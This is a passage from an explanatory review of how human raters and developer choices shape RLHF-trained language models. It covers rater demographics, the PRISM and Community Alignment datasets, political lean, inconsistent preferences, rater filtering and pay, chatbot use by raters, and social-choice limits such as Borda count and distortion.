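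*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with larger datasets. They collected 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were, then trained a language model with the same kind of design as a reward model to predict each person's rating. Telling the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people in its training data, but giving it an ID number for each rater improved them much more. For people it had not seen, adding demographic details to the text barely improved its predictions. The model had apparently been using unusual combinations of traits to identify individual raters.

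The two studies are compatible. If 50% of women and 45% of men call an answer toxic, knowing a rater's gender barely helps predict that rater's judgment, but a model trained on thousands of ratings can still learn the difference.

The swaps in Ali and colleagues' experiment, which replaced an all-male pool with an all-female one, were also more extreme than any a company is likely to make. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of women, raising that share from 30% to 50% would lower toxicity by only about 0.007. But the training sets were small. The study's 138 Black participants together supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality, and the researchers cut the White participants' data to match. A company with a hundred times as much data might see larger effects.

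### Raters and technical settings on one scale

Ali and colleagues also varied the training while using the whole pool's ratings, and concluded that technical choices had even stronger effects than demographics. To support this, their summary compares relative percentages for the technical choices with percentage points for the groups. On the same scale, a 22% larger reduction in toxicity is close to a change of 3.4 percentage points, though it sounds much bigger.

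| Change | Quality | How the paper puts it | Difference on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | 3.4 percentage points | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | Toxicity | 22% | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | 53% | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity | About 8 times | 0.139 |
| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity | Nearly 6 times | 0.203 |
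| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.7 percentage points | 0.046 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 5.0 percentage points | 0.049 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Emotional awareness | About 3 times | 0.055 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each by how it compares with the rest. For toxicity, the choice of algorithm and the handling of disagreement mattered two to six times as much as the raters' gender. The rating scale mattered only slightly more than gender. For emotional awareness, changing the algorithm had about the same effect as changing the group of raters. The paper's conclusion is therefore right about some settings but overstated as a general rule.

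The largest difference in the table comes from keeping only unanimous ratings, and it is also the least surprising. Raters agreed completely on only about one answer in seven, so this rule discards most of the data, and any method would struggle to learn from what is left.

Compared with an untrained model, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, and averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229. A majority vote lowered it by 0.158, barely more than the 0.146 from picking one rater's score at random. Averaging, voting and random picking all leave one score per answer, so the amount of data doesn't explain why averaging did better than the other two.

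Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives that carry useful information. That may be so, but averaging also hides who disagreed, and it worked nearly as well as keeping all the individual ratings. A simpler reading is that training works better when the ratings show how bad an answer is. An average can separate an answer that everyone finds appalling from one that most people find slightly rude, which a vote often can't do. Either way, the developer can choose between voting and averaging without recruiting new raters.

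It is unclear how far these numbers apply to a commercial chatbot. The prompts were all about gender, where men and women might be expected to differ more than on other topics. People rated single answers, whereas RLHF usually asks them to choose between two. The researchers created the two-point scale by converting five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so no one gave ratings on a two-point scale. DPO skips the separate reward model, so the experiment can't show how much of a group's view a reward model would preserve.

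### Letting different people pick the winner

Ali and colleagues showed everyone answers from the same narrow pool, but in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let people choose what to talk about. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Some conversations could be about anything, while others were about the participant's own values or a topic that divides their community. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

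The models' ranking depended on who rated them and on the subject of the conversation. Google's palm-2 fell four places among Americans, and mistral-7b rose seven places in Africa. The small open model zephyr-7b did well on controversial topics and poorly in free conversation, while claude-2 did the reverse. A company can therefore change which model wins by changing what its raters talk about, without replacing any of them. Religious and irreligious people rated answers differently even within groups of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?"

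Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people from a sample matched to the US census, selected the model each panel rated highest, and measured how much other Americans liked it. Smaller panels more often chose a worse model. All-male panels chose worse for the country as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels of 100 seemed to choose models that Americans liked slightly more on average than those chosen by representative panels, but these choices left non-white participants worse off.

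No panel could have pleased everyone. The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others, well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred another model more than half the time. Not all of this disagreement reflects lasting differences in values, since replies were limited to about 50 words and the same person might well choose a different model for the next question.

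PRISM is good evidence that the choice of raters affects which finished model ranks first. It is weaker evidence about how raters affect training, because the panels only chose from a fixed set of models. The participants were also English-speaking online workers, and the full sample leaned White, Western and educated.

### When the answers are all alike

Recruiting varied raters achieves little if they never see an answer that appeals to their values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes two secular replies, a devout rater has to choose between them for some other reason, such as warmth or length.

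The Bradley-Terry model shows exactly what goes missing. Write an answer's score as

$$r = w\,t + q$$

where t is 1 if the answer appeals to faith and 0 if it doesn't, w is how much raters value that, and q covers everything else. The chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$r(A) - r(B) = w\,(t_A - t_B) + (q_A - q_B)$$

If both answers are secular, t is 0 for each and w drops out. The developer then can't learn anything about w from the raters' choices, however many devout raters it hires.

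Zhang and colleagues found that this is common. They had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies to everyday prompts that the researchers had written or edited to express different values. One contrast set secular and rational values against traditional ones, and another set self-expression against survival, meaning economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country, but in English the 21 language models nearly all favoured secular answers and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer. Sampling the words more randomly did not reliably help.

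The researchers then tested whether ideal raters could overcome the problem. They took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick, in every pair, the answer closer to one chosen value, such as tradition. These are the best conditions for the view that raters are to blame, because the judge applies the desired value to every choice. They tried four ways of learning from these choices, including DPO and GRPO. With ordinary candidate answers, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. Using PRISM's original answers, written by 21 different models, did not solve the problem.

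Asking a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values did work. Models retrained with those candidates beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The same GPT-4o judge picked the training answers and graded the results, so the test shows that the models learned GPT-4o's notion of tradition, which a traditional person might not recognise. But every condition used the same judge, and only the candidate answers differed.

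By the definitions used here, this is a developer's choice. Better raters would not have fixed it, while using different candidate answers fixed much of it with the same judge. Some studies may therefore underestimate how much raters matter. A company that diversifies its raters but keeps showing them near-identical answers could see no change in the model and wrongly conclude that raters' backgrounds are irrelevant.

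Even when the answers vary, a uniform pool of raters would pick the same kind every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the answers and the raters in their dataset, Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinion divided instead of guessing from one rater's choice.

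### Political lean

Critics have often blamed the choice of raters for chatbots' politics. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) provided early evidence by comparing models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's original davinci model matched people who had not finished high school (0.810) slightly better than people with postgraduate education (0.784). The order was reversed in text-davinci-003, a later version tuned with human feedback, which scored 0.664 for the first group and 0.703 for the second.

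That reversal is weak evidence that well-educated researchers and raters influenced the model. The tuned model matched every educational group worse than the original had, and this drop was larger than its tilt toward the well-educated. The tilt had already appeared in two earlier tuned versions, so the last round of training can't have been its only source. These models are now of historical interest, and later research has found other causes for chatbots' politics.

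The leftward lean has persisted in recent models. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged about −8, which was not reliably different from zero. *POW* (2025) compared 27 models and found that newer ones tended to have default positions further to the left but would express a wider range of positions when asked. The share of the political spectrum that a model would cover ranged from 1% to 67%. A model's default opinion and its refusal to voice any other are separate problems, and a developer can reduce one while the other grows.

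Much of the political lean seems to be there before any rater sees the model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the training data of open models and found that all of it skewed left. The models' political stances correlated strongly with the data, and most of the models already had those stances before the later stages of training. The correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the stances, but the timing makes it hard to blame raters for most of them.

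*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data. The same people's choices can therefore produce different scores depending on which model the developer starts from.

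*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through the later stages of training. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Training on widely used preference datasets then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem. When the researchers behind *Value Drifts* built artificial datasets whose paired answers differed sharply in values, preference training could override what the model had learned from the examples. A company hoping to change its chatbot's politics by hiring different raters would therefore have to give them answers that differ in values, and it might achieve more by having them write the example answers for fine-tuning.

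## Whether raters' answers record real preferences

Replacing one group of raters with another only makes sense if raters have preferences to report. Survey researchers have doubted this about ordinary opinion questions since the 1960s, and Ghafouri and colleagues extend the doubt to RLHF. They identify three premises in the standard procedure: each rater has a preference about the answers shown, the task captures that preference, and pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Most critics question the third premise, for example by asking for reward models that preserve minority views. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, and if raters' answers are not preferences, a fair way of combining them is of little use.

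They accept that the premises hold well enough when one answer is plainly better than the other. They are more doubtful about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may never have considered the question before being asked.

### Four kinds of answer

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their later answers on several issues bore little relation to their earlier ones. Many seemed to have no opinion but to have answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

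The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations come to mind. This helps explain why people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, and why they can choose A over B and then assign B a higher value.

Ghafouri and colleagues add measurement artefacts, where the task doesn't work as intended or the rater misreads it, and genuine preferences, which should stay much the same from day to day and when the wording changes. They looked for all four in the PRISM data, where people from many countries scored chatbots' replies. In 44 cases, a participant's scores for identical replies from the same model to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

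| Kind of answer | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave it out or count it less |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask the question better and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
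| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The greeting example is inconclusive. PRISM's participants scored up to four replies to an opening message, so a bland greeting might reasonably lose points beside a better one. The researchers also sorted the cases by judgement. They classed greetings as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores, so their finding that every inconsistent score on a greeting was a non-attitude follows from how they classified them. They picked the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the table can't show how often people give the same score twice.

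They do report more broadly that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar pairs they rated. This figure probably overstates the problem. An appendix counts about 44,000 similar pairs in PRISM, close to the 48,000 that would come from pairing four replies to each of the 8,011 opening messages. If the pairs do come from there, most of these people were scoring different replies to the same message, as PRISM asked them to do.

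Their evidence on wording is better. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, a single researcher identified three pairs of prompts as making the same request in different words. The same person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Three pairs is a small sample, but it is hard to think of a value system that would separate those two requests.

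### What filtering removes

An obvious remedy for inconsistent raters is to drop them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice, so they had to measure consistency indirectly. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. The researchers then divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores the prompts in a theme similarly, while a ratio of 1 means that the theme has no bearing on the scores.

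Raters below the median ratio, the more consistent half, scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm, on average, than raters above it. This is the gap between the two halves of the pool, though the paper's abstract presents it as the shift that filtering causes. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points, half as much.

The researchers also simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they report that verdicts changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters could serve, but also on 11 when only the less consistent half could.

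It is unclear whether the filter removes noise or people with unusual views. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about medicines, three about safe doses and two about how to poison someone. A rater who gives the safe ones 0 and the dangerous ones 100, and whose scores elsewhere split evenly between 0 and 100, gets a ratio of about 1.2, which counts as worse than random. A rater who gives all five prompts 100 gets a ratio of zero and counts as perfectly consistent, so the filter would drop the more discerning rater.

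Across the dataset, the more inconsistent a rater was on this measure, the less harm they saw (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. But the same correlation would also appear if some raters treated a whole topic as off limits and gave it consistently high harm scores, while others judged each request on its merits and gave lower, more varied scores. The data can't show which explanation is right, so a developer who filtered on this measure might be choosing strict raters over lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering improves a reward model.

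Ordinary quality control carries a similar risk. *NUTMEG* (2025), which proposes a way to remove noise while keeping real disagreement between groups, warns that current models of rater competence treat the consensus as correct, so valid minority answers can disappear. A developer can always raise an agreement score by discarding answers that differ, but *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that the new score then describes only the remaining data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that high agreement scores require removing divergent raters or labels, which is too strong a claim because people often agree on easy questions without any such filtering.

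### The same comparison three days later

PRISM and PluriHarms collected scores, whereas RLHF usually collects comparisons, which might be steadier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small direct test. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal facts about the participant, and the other was written without it. Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

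The ten raters preferred the same answer the second time 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". They could also answer "about the same", so in some of the mismatches they lost a preference rather than reversing it. With so few raters, the gap between 74% and 59% could be chance.

If 68% is roughly right, though, much of the disagreement between raters in the early RLHF projects, who agreed with each other 63% to 77% of the time, may come from individuals changing their answers rather than from lasting differences in taste or values. On the same comparisons, people can't on average agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. Those projects used different tasks, so the figures can't be compared directly, but a developer could measure both rates on the same comparisons. If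 raters agree with themselves much more often than with each other, they have stable differences, and pooling everyone's choices into one score discards them. Equal rates would mean there are no stable differences to preserve.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items to check raters' consistency would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank the other raters by consistency. On 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 70% could easily score anywhere between 50% and 90%.

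### Instructions, tools and pay

Some of the trouble comes from how developers set up the work. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating questions won't reveal the difference, but interviewing raters or giving them concrete criteria might. The wording of a question also indicates whose view the rater should give. Among Coyne's examples in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asking which answer best fits company policy invites raters to think like the designers, while asking whether most people would find an answer offensive invites them to report the public's view.

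People may be more likely to answer a question the same way twice if it is narrower, but the evidence is slight. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judging how similar two answers were repeated their rating in 16 of 24 cases when asked about overall similarity, 18 when asked only about form, and 19 when asked only about meaning.

There is much better evidence that guidance and tools matter. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check three comparable sets of preference pairs under different conditions. They then used each set to improve a reward model that had averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks.

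| What annotators had to work with | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, chatbots and a strict procedure for checking facts and code | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is hard to explain that way. The chatbots probably don't explain it either, since letting language models filter the pairs without people added only 0.1 in a related test. The annotators were the same throughout, so the weaker labels resulted from a developer's choice, as defined here, rather than from the raters.

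There is less evidence on pay. Raters paid a fixed amount per item earn more by going faster, and the company can't see how much effort they put into each answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model this as a contract. The company pays a base wage, hides test questions among the ordinary ones, and adds a bonus for raters who do well enough on them. Raters who know about the bonus adjust their effort to it, so extra test questions help less than they would in a standard statistical test. With n questions, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), whereas the error of a standard test falls exponentially.

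In an experiment on Prolific, the recruiting site, these hidden questions revealed raters' behaviour better than standard attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. This result is useful for catching careless raters, but it doesn't show that higher pay produces better labels. The test questions must also have nearly certain answers, so a rater who thinks hard about a contested comparison would earn the same bonus as one who tosses a coin, provided both get the test questions right. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that comparisons have no true label to check against and that a rater's work is hard to trace through to the quality of the finished model.

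### Raters who pass the work to a chatbot

Some paid participants submit a chatbot's answers instead of their own. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 Americans in the summer of 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded what the participants copied and pasted. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, as chatbot users, including those who admitted it. When they asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but with about 50 people per group, the drop from 8% could be chance.

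Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly. At least 27% of participants still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Speed checks would not have caught the chatbot users, because they were no faster than everyone else.

These participants were writing text, so the percentages don't apply to RLHF raters, who mostly click on A or B. For clicking tasks, carelessness may be a bigger risk than chatbot use. The suspected chatbot users got a multiple-choice comprehension question right only 67% of the time, against 91% for the others, although the leading chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of these users had a chatbot do the writing and clicked through the rest without much attention.

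Researchers who spot chatbot answers don't always discard them. Of 100 researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 had seen chatbot-written answers in their crowdsourced data, and about one in seven of those researchers had kept them without special treatment.

Checking whether raters agree won't solve this, because chatbots now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the two across 14 labelling studies using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement. On the harder tasks, humans agreed with each other at 0.28, while recent models agreed with humans at 0.29 to 0.44. A rater who pasted every question into a chatbot might therefore look like one of the team's better raters. If several raters did this, their answers would also be more alike. In Xu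 and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot answers were much closer in meaning to each other than the human ones were.

### Errors that raters share

Random errors do less damage to RLHF than one might expect. Return to the flat sourdough loaf, and suppose that 75% of people with a view prefer answer A, but half of the raters have no view and toss a coin. A's share of the votes falls to 62.5%, and the fitted gap between the scores shrinks from 1.10 to 0.51. A still wins. If the model starts out even between the answers, halving the weight of the KL penalty from 1 to 0.5 raises A's chance from 62.5% to 74%, almost the 75% it would have had at the original weight without the coin-tossers. (This works only if the coin-tossing is spread evenly. Where it is concentrated on a few topics, those topics lose influence.)

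Errors in the same direction don't cancel when judgements are pooled. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk build on this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggesting that stressful work could change what raters reward. If a fraction f of judgements come from stressed raters, and stress raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the pooled preference for that kind of answer rises by f × δ.

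Suppose two answers are equally good but one is more comforting. If strained raters cast a fifth of the votes, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer, that answer wins 53% of the votes instead of 50%. Collecting ten times as many votes would only measure the 53% more precisely. A model trained on these votes with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 would give the comforting answer 77% of the time.

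Agreement checks would not detect the problem, because two raters would now agree slightly more often than before. These checks also miss any other error that a whole team shares, whether it comes from exhaustion, misleading instructions, use of the same chatbot or a preference for answers that agree with them. Adding similar raters or dropping those who disagree won't help. Detecting such errors requires comparing the team with people who work under different conditions, or with an outside standard.

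It is not known whether strain has this effect. Reporters and researchers have documented distress among content moderators and safety labellers, who face violent material, high volumes and little support, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Their numbers are illustrative. They predict that raters will increasingly favour unconditional emotional validation as their exposure to disturbing content grows, and that the effect on models will be strongest for prompts about distress or loneliness. Testing the claim about exposure requires companies' records of who rated what and when. If preferences stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would seriously weaken the hypothesis. A chatbot's warmth alone would be weak evidence for it, because the developer may have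 intended that warmth.

### Faults of management and of the forced choice

A forced choice makes raters state a preference even when they have none. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that a two-way choice can hide indecision or a conflict between one person's values. It can also make people seem more opposed than they are. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges could declare a tie. Two judges gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one judge saw a tie and the other did not. If the undecided judges had been forced to choose and had picked at random, opposite verdicts would have risen to at least 33%.

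Random picks between equally good answers do the reward model little harm, because an even split correctly gives them equal scores. Undecided raters do more harm when they share a habit, such as picking the longer answer, because the habit then looks like a preference for length. Letting raters declare ties, and keeping those ties in the data, would avoid much of this. OpenAI's researchers dropped ties from InstructGPT's data, but they didn't have to, because versions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow ties already existed.

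| Fault | Most promising repair | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or rushed answers | Hidden test questions, and pay that doesn't reward haste | Rater fault |
| Answers from a chatbot | Better recruitment, clear rules and monitoring | Rater fault |
| Strain shared by a team, if it affects choices | Better working conditions | Rater fault |
| Different readings of "helpful" | Concrete criteria with examples | Developer's choice |
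| No means of checking an answer | Search tools and a checking procedure | Developer's choice |
| No preference, but a choice is compulsory | Options for "tie" and "unsure" | Developer's choice |
| A preference that changes with the day or the wording | Repeated questions can reveal it but not remove it | Shared human limit |

Better management could therefore fix or reduce most of these faults, which fits Ghafouri and colleagues' conclusion that RLHF need not be abandoned. Preferences that people construct on the spot are harder to fix, because careful, well-paid raters have them too. Asking people to approve written principles instead of comparing answers has the same problem, since they may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". An "unsure" button would not help much either, because the person who gave the Kanye West reply 87 and then 54 may well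 have felt sure both times.

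## What is lost when many people's comparisons become one score

Critics who draw on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, argue that RLHF can steer a model towards the wrong answer even if a developer has solved every problem described so far. This could happen even with raters who are honest and careful, know what they want, and together represent the public. Each comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly, and the reward model combines the preferences of people who disagree into one score.

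### Mild majorities and strong minorities

The earlier example from Casper and colleagues is a simple case of the problem. A is always worth 1, while B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, so A wins 60% of the comparisons although B is worth 4 on average. A's fitted score is therefore higher than B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If a model starts out equally likely to choose either, training at β = 1 makes it choose A 60% of the time, and the average value is 2.2. At β = 10 it chooses A 98% of the time, and the average falls to 1.05.

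Casper and colleagues describe the 60% as cases in which the evaluator overlooks B's value. On that reading, B is always worth 10, and raters with more knowledge, more time or better tools would notice. The failure is then the raters' fault, or the result of a developer's choice if the raters had no way to check.

The same numbers could also come from people who fully understand B and want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. For the poorer minority, the information may decide whether they can afford to go. Everyone reports their preference correctly, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. More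 careful raters would make the same choices, and a more representative pool would not help if the students who need the grant were still a minority in it.

The pooled comparisons can't distinguish a rater who overlooked B from a student who didn't want it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, which includes both lapses of attention and the rater's income. Asking the same person again would help a little, because someone who overlooks B at random may notice it next time. But someone who always overlooks B would still look like someone with no use for it, unless the developer explained B and asked again.

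### Ranking answers by how often they win

When there are more than two candidate answers, the result also depends on how the fit combines all the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its chance of beating another candidate drawn at random.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. At the best fit, no small change to the score r(y) of an answer y improves the match with the data. This happens only when

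$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \text{ beats } z)\big]$$

where z is a random rival. The right side is the Borda count of y, and the left side is the win rate that the scores predict. The left side rises with r(y), so whichever answer wins more often gets the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating the results of tournaments.

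Borda count is often a sensible rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks answers by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each. Halpern and colleagues note that it tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. That may suit a product with millions of users, but it also gives bland answers an advantage.

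*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with summaries. A third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The rest value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and medium ones only 1, yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count, which is its average win rate against the others. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry model with these values, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, against 49.8% for each of the others. It wins two thirds of them only if everyone always picks the summary they value more.

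A more serious weakness is that the ranking depends on which other answers the developer includes. In the flat sourdough loaf example, 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Suppose the developer adds three rewordings of B that everyone agrees are slightly worse than the original, and 75% of raters still prefer A to each of them. A wins 75% of its comparisons. B wins 25% against A but 100% against each of its rewordings, for an average of 81%. B now gets the higher score, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this situation is plausible, though raters would have to agree about which copy is best.

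Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in real opinions. For 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, they estimated how much different political groups valued each reply and calculated Borda counts. Showing some replies more often than others could change the ranking for 306 questions, and could change which reply came first for 136. This suggests that the problem extends beyond invented examples, although survey replies aren't chatbot answers and the values came from a model of how people choose.

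Developers can reduce this effect and still fit a single score. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the fit that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, so the weight of near-copies no longer adds up. The developer has to choose how to measure whether two answers are close. Developers can also have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. The fit then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, and A comes first again, but this discards how the vote was split.

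Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so they can't adjust one score alone. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, as a result, a simple reward model can score one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Why some wavering helps

So far people have mostly chosen the option they value more every time. Real raters waver, and in the Bradley-Terry model they waver most when they have least at stake. Rescale the values in the A/B example to run from 0 to 1, so that A is worth 0.1 to everyone and B is worth 1 to 40% of people and 0 to the rest. Write k for how sharply choices follow value. A person who values the options at u(A) and u(B) chooses A with probability

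$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

(The papers on this subject call k β, but β already stands for optimisation pressure here.)

At k = 5, the 40% of people who value B highly choose A only 1% of the time, while the 60% who mildly prefer A choose it 62% of the time. A wins 0.4 × 0.011 + 0.6 × 0.622, or about 38%, of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model rightly favours B. At k = 50, the people who mildly prefer A choose it 99% of the time, and A wins about 60% of the pooled comparisons. The reward model starts to favour A at around k = 16.

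In this model, more decisive raters make the result worse. Raters with mild preferences waver more, so they move the pooled total less than raters with strong ones, and the total reflects strength of preference even though no single choice does. Some forms of quality control could remove that information. If a developer had each rater judge a pair five times and kept only the more frequent choice, the mild majority at k = 5 would favour A 72% of the time instead of 62%, and with enough repeats its preference would look as firm as the strong minority's. But wavering helps only if raters waver because they have little at stake. If they waver because they are tired or distracted, it is not evidence of what they value.

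*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes how this affects people with strong preferences. Under some simplifying assumptions, standard fitting averages everyone's values but weights each person by how much their choices vary. Someone who chooses between two answers by coin toss has a variance of 0.25, while someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time has a variance of 0.01. This weight multiplies the strength of the person's preferences, and in the paper's formula the product levels off instead of falling to zero. Caring more therefore brings no more influence beyond a certain point, but Aouad and colleagues go too far when they conclude that RLHF ignores the people who care most.

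Nobody knows k for real raters, but we can make a rough guess from the small retest described in the previous section. Ten people repeated 68% of their verdicts after three days, which is what we would see if they picked the answer they preferred 80% of the time. That rate implies a typical value gap between answers of 1.39/k, which is only 3% of the full range of value if k is 50, but 28% if k is 5. A k nearer 5 seems more plausible, and at that level pooled comparisons get the A/B example right. However, the retest had only ten raters, and some of their changes of mind may have had nothing to do with how strongly they preferred an answer.

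### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the problem can get in the worst case. It divides the average value people would get from the best possible policy by the average they get from the policy a method produces. The method's distortion is the largest this ratio can be across all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that people may get only a quarter of the value they could have had, as they do when a model always chooses A over B.

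If each person makes a single comparison, every method faces populations on which its distortion is at least

$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

provided there are enough candidate answers. This holds even with unlimited raters.

| k | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0.1 more | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee, D(k) | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty, D(k)² |
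|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25 |
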